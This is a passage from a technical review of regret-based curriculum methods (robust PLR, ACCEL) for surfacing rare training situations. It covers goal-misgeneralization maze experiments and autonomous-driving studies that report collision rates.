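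The study compared domain randomization with robust PLR and ACCEL, and tested each regret-based method with two ways of scoring levels. Exact regret was the best possible return minus the agent's current average. A shortest-path algorithm calculated the best return in the cheese worlds, but Keys and Chests required comparing 21,600 orders of collecting keys and chests for each level. Few real tasks would allow the best return to be calculated exactly. Estimated regret, which resembles MaxMC, replaced the best possible return with the agent's highest return on the level so far.

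After training, each agent played 256 levels from the revealing generator. Agents trained by domain randomization with a low share of revealing levels did well on ordinary levels but poorly on these. They had kept their skills but learned the wrong goal, so they went to the corner or the dish, or hoarded keys.

### What regret did to the share

Regret-based methods selected revealing levels disproportionately often in nearly every configuration. When 1% of levels were revealing, most agents trained with these methods learned the intended goal. In Cheese in the Corner, all of them did, while domain randomization needed about ten times as many revealing levels for the same result. Robust PLR with estimated regret was the weakest combination. ACCEL with exact regret worked in all three worlds at every nonzero share of revealing levels tested, including 1 in 100,000.

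In the corner world, the mouse's regret on ordinary levels is close to 0 once it has mastered them. When the generator places the cheese elsewhere, the mouse walks past it to the corner, and its regret is close to 1. The level goes to the top of the buffer and stays there until the mouse learns to fetch the cheese.

Black ice probably gave the opposite result because even a good driver earns little reward on an icy track, whereas the cheese gives the same reward in a revealing maze as in an ordinary one. Regret prioritization gives a rare situation high priority only if a better policy would earn much more reward there.

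Like MaxMC, estimated regret is too low wherever the agent has never done well. In Keys and Chests, teachers using estimated regret did not reliably raise the share of revealing levels, and ACCEL did worse than domain randomization. According to the study, this happened because chests are scarce on revealing levels, so the agent seldom achieves a high return there by chance. ACCEL was affected more than robust PLR, apparently because its edits multiply any levels with high estimated regret, including the wrong ones.

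### Sixteen levels out of 1.5 million

In the cheese worlds, the agents trained for 200 million steps in batches of 256 levels, with 128 steps on each level. ACCEL generated about one batch of new levels for every batch it trained on, or roughly 1.56 million new levels in total. At a share of 1 in 100,000, only about 16 of them were revealing.

ACCEL turned these few levels into many by making copies with 12 small changes each, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting position. In the main experiments, none of these changes moved the cheese, so edited copies of a revealing level were almost always revealing too. In the corner world, the original levels had at most about 16 cheese positions, but edited copies of them were apparently enough for the agents to learn to fetch cheese across most of the maze.

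Robust PLR generated about twice as many new levels as ACCEL but could only replay them unchanged. Once the mouse had learned a maze, that maze's regret fell, and the buffer had no similar maze to replace it.

When the researchers moved the cheese around one fixed maze, some agents trained with the better methods still failed at particular positions and succeeded at neighbouring ones. A designer who tested a few positions could easily miss these failures.

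### A level never sampled cannot be replayed

If the generator never produces a revealing level, robust PLR has none to store, however good its regret estimate is. Nearly the same problem occurs when revealing levels are very rare, because a whole run may not generate one.

Mead and colleagues give a similar reason for the poor results of replay methods on their largest mazes.

Editing can get round this if an edit can create the missing feature. The study compared four versions of ACCEL, which differed in how they treated that feature:

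| Type of edit | Can it make an ordinary level revealing? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the level's type | No | Strong when the generator supplies a few revealing levels |
| Resets the type at the training share on every edit | Rarely, when the share is small | Weaker, because most copies of a revealing level become ordinary |
| Resets the type on about 65% of edits | Rarely, when the share is small | In between |
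| Chooses the type without regard to the share | Yes | Fills the buffer with revealing levels even at a share of 0 |

The last version worked with both exact and estimated regret. In the corner world, its final edit moved the cheese to a random place. This did not require identifying the corner as a stand-in, but someone had to make the cheese's position a parameter that edits could change. Likewise, ACCEL cannot create icy roads in a simulator that has no ice setting.

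Including milder versions of the rare case in training sometimes helped the regret-based methods. In another test, the generator placed the cheese only in a small region near the corner, while the test levels placed it anywhere. Domain randomization did poorly regardless of the region's size. The regret-based methods selected the unusual positions more often and in some cases learned to find the cheese across the whole maze.

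Learned simulators have a similar limit. *Imagined Autocurricula* (Güzel, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) trains an agent entirely inside a world model, a network that has learned from recordings to predict the next image. Its version of PLR stores starting states from the recordings, along with how long to simulate from each. The model can produce new sequences, but its training data gives no information about hazards absent from the recordings.

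The score in *Imagined Autocurricula* also favours good surprises more strongly than positive value loss does, because it discards every negative TD error before summing the rest. With no discounting, an episode with errors of +5 and then −100 has a sum of 5 at the first step, whereas positive value loss is 0 at that step because the −100 outweighs the +5.

### Would a simpler method have worked?

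Longer training helped domain randomization a little. In Cheese on a Dish at a share of 1 in 1,000, its agents gradually stopped pursuing the dish after 200 million steps. At lower shares, even 1.5 billion steps left them below the level that most regret-based methods reached in 200 million. Regret-based training took about twice as long per run in the cheese worlds, but needing fewer steps still saves a lot of time.

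The results depended considerably on the agent's inputs. Cheese on a Dish normally uses six observation channels for the dish's position and one for the cheese's, which biases the agent towards the dish. With one channel for each, every method was fairly robust even at small shares of revealing levels. Adding dish channels hurt domain randomization, while the regret-based methods kept selecting revealing levels at about the same rate. A low share of revealing levels therefore does not always cause misgeneralization, and the results for domain randomization depend partly on an encoding that deliberately favours the dish.

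Selecting levels by lowest return instead of highest regret failed. In the corner world, the cheese was unreachable in about 80% of the levels in the buffer, compared with about 18% of ordinary levels from the generator. The agents did badly even on ordinary levels, probably because they rarely received a reward to learn from.

These results are good evidence that regret prioritization can bring up rare situations that expose a bad habit. But every failure in these worlds is a missed or delayed reward, never a penalty, and the study does not test whether regret prioritization would favour a severe failure over a frequent minor one.

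### Sorting driving data by predicted collisions

Driving experiments can test rare cases that are physically dangerous. In *Embedding Synthetic Off-Policy Experience for Autonomous Driving via Zero-Shot Curricula*, Bronstein, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022) used more than 14,000 hours of driving recorded by the self-driving company Waymo, most of it uneventful. In a random sample they inspected, about half of the scenes had no other moving road users.

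Bronstein and colleagues prioritized scenes by predicted danger, not regret. Waymo routinely replays recorded scenes in a simulator with experimental driving software in control, and notes when the software causes a collision or near-miss. The researchers trained a network to predict these outcomes from the recording, using about 5,600 scenes with a bad outcome and 80,000 without. The network can identify danger even in scenes where nothing went wrong on the real road. They then scored over 5 million ten-second scenes and sorted them into ten equal groups by difficulty.

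The agent learned by imitating recorded driving, without a reward. Three versions trained on a tenth of the data and favoured hard scenes, with no importance weights to correct for the skew. One trained only on the hardest group. Another sampled evenly across the difficulty scores, which under the published settings gives the hardest group about 57% of draws. The third started with equal shares from each group and shifted gradually until the hardest group supplied about 36%.

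The table shows results, averaged over ten runs, on 20,000 scenes drawn at their natural frequency. A failure is a collision or a departure from the road or the route. Progress is the distance travelled relative to the recorded car's distance.

| Training data | Collisions | All failures | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scenes | 1.46% | 3.33% | 81.2% |
| Random tenth | 1.50% | 3.28% | 81.1% |
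| Easiest tenth | 4.15% | 5.91% | 81.9% |
| Hardest tenth | 1.23% | 3.10% | 78.0% |
| Even spread over scores | 1.17% | 3.07% | 80.7% |
| Gradual shift to hard scenes | 1.25% | 2.92% | 80.5% |

Favouring hard scenes in training prevented roughly two or three collisions per 1,000 scenes, while ten times as much ordinary data made no clear difference. The gains were largest on the hardest test scenes. On easier ones, the agents trained on the hardest tenth or the even spread did no better than the random baseline, or did worse, leaving the road and route more often. Training on only the hardest 1% raised the overall failure rate to 3.66%.

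Collisions may have fallen partly because the agent drove less. In a busier test where some of the other vehicles reacted to the agent, the evenly spread version collided in 1.16% of scenes, compared with 1.47% for the random baseline, but it also made less progress (75.5% compared with 84.6%).

### Did the agent's own errors point to danger?

Bronstein and colleagues also tried a method modelled on PER that sampled more often from groups where the agent's recent training loss was high, without using the difficulty scores. The loss is high where a second network can easily tell the agent's driving from the recorded driving. A sharpness setting controlled how strongly the loss affected sampling.

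The groups with higher predicted danger received more draws. At the sharper setting, the hardest group held 10% of the data but soon received at least 75% of draws. Few other checks compare an agent-based priority with a separate measure of danger. This one covers only broad groups, and its measure of danger is itself a prediction. It also uses an imitation loss instead of a TD error, and it includes no harmless noisy scenes, which might also have been drawn more often.

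The importance weights then had a surprising effect on collisions. The random baseline was 1.50%.

| Correction exponent β | Mild sharpness | Strong sharpness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no correction) | 1.32% | 1.06% |
| 0.5 | 1.39% | 1.47% |
| 1 (full correction) | 1.63% | 1.99% |

Full correction should restore the target of uniform sampling, but at strong sharpness it led to more collisions than the baseline, likely because of noise. If the hardest group makes up 75% of draws and the other nine groups share the rest equally, each scene from those nine groups gets a weight of about 3.6. By the measure used earlier for icy tracks, about 3.3 weighted scenes then provide as much information as one unweighted scene.

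The uncorrected version did best even though the test used natural frequencies. This is possible because the training loss measures how closely the agent imitates recorded drivers, not how often it crashes. Close imitation on thousands of empty roads lowers the average loss without preventing many crashes. Giving hard scenes extra weight can bring the training target closer to the safety measure, although it makes the scene frequencies less realistic.

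Bronstein and colleagues tried 15 adaptive settings, including some with a further adjustment to the weights, and collision rates ranged from 1.06% to 2.33%. Because 1.06% is the best of 15 results on one test set, the rate would probably be a little higher on new scenes.

### ACCEL at intersections

*Automatic Curriculum Learning for Driving Scenarios* (Abouelazm, Weinstein and colleagues, 2025) used ACCEL in CARLA, a driving simulator. The agent used camera images to drive through intersections without traffic lights. Each level set the road layout, the destinations, the positions of vehicles and obstacles, and how the other vehicles behaved. The editor could add or remove a vehicle, change its speed or move the agent's destination. Each level's score was its positive value loss.

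As training went on, the curriculum's scenes became more crowded than random ones. These are the collision rates at intersections held back from training:

| Traffic, as a share of the maximum | Fixed scenes | Domain randomization | ACCEL-style curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 53% | 29% | 20% |
| 75% | 67% | 45% | 32% |
| 100% | 83% | 65% | 44% |

The agent trained on the curriculum was also slightly faster than the one trained by domain randomization, so it did not avoid collisions by moving slowly. All the percentages are whole numbers, which suggests about 100 test scenes per traffic level. If so, the nine-point gap in light traffic could be chance, while the 21-point gap in the heaviest traffic is about three standard errors. The figures also do not show how much the results would vary if the agents were retrained with different random seeds.

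When an agent collides in 20% to 44% of intersections, collisions are its most common outcome after success, so reducing them is nearly the same task as improving average performance. The results support using regret to train agents on demanding traffic, but they provide little evidence about a hazard that a competent driver meets once in 100,000 trips.

### Prioritizing thousands of recorded scenes

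*Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (Koprulu, Paz et al., 2026) tested PLR on a much larger scale. It used scenes recorded by Waymo in GPUDrive, a simulator that runs hundreds of scenes at once. One policy drove every controlled vehicle, and the reward depended on whether the vehicle reached its destination, collided or left the road.

With 1,000 training scenes, PLR agents reached a 99% success rate on new scenes a billion steps earlier than agents trained with domain randomization, a 77% reduction in training time. With 80,000 scenes, PLR with learnability needed 72% fewer steps. A simple rule that favoured scenes with many vehicles did equally well at that scale, although with 1,000 scenes it was much slower than PLR.

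Success here means reaching the destination, even if the car hits another vehicle on the way, because episodes continue after a collision. Koprulu and colleagues therefore added a stricter version of learnability that counts only arrivals without a collision or a departure from the road. They also report collision rates, but their main claim is about how quickly agents learn, not how safe they finally become.

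Maximum Monte Carlo and the other regret estimates increasingly selected crowded scenes. The learnability scores moved towards scenes with few vehicles, because one failure changes the success rate more there. Learnability is 0.25 if one vehicle out of two fails, but about 0.05 if one out of 20 fails. A busy junction where one car regularly crashes could therefore rank below a quiet road where one car gets stuck.

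The original PLR score, the absolute value error, rises when an agent receives a crash penalty, and it correlated with how often agents collided. But with 1,000 scenes it performed worst of the PLR scores and only slightly better than domain randomization. The correlation is also weak evidence that the score finds dangerous scenes, because it was measured across agents from early and late in training, and early agents make large prediction errors and crash often in any scene.

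This version of PLR can select only from recorded scenes. GPUDrive identifies each scene by a number, so ACCEL would need a new tool to move or add vehicles while keeping the scene drivable. Shared control still adds some variety, because an improved policy changes how every car moves and creates new conflicts in old scenes, but it cannot add a road layout or a kind of road user that the recordings lack.

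### Few studies measure harm

Most experiments with regret-based curricula measure returns or success rates in mazes, games and racing. Güzel and colleagues, for example, tested theirs on seven video games. Some work with robots comes closer to measuring harm. In their navigation study, Wang and colleagues counted only trials without a collision.

The three driving studies do report collision rates, though only two of them use regret-based methods. These studies are examples, and there may be others on driving, robots or aircraft. Koprulu and colleagues cite two earlier studies that applied methods from the PAIRED and ACCEL family in CARLA, one of them by Abouelazm and colleagues.

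Even these measures ignore how severe a collision was. A scraped bumper and a high-speed crash both count once, so a method could lower the collision rate while making the remaining crashes worse. Bronstein and colleagues acknowledge that their difficulty labels don't account for severity and suggest adding it.
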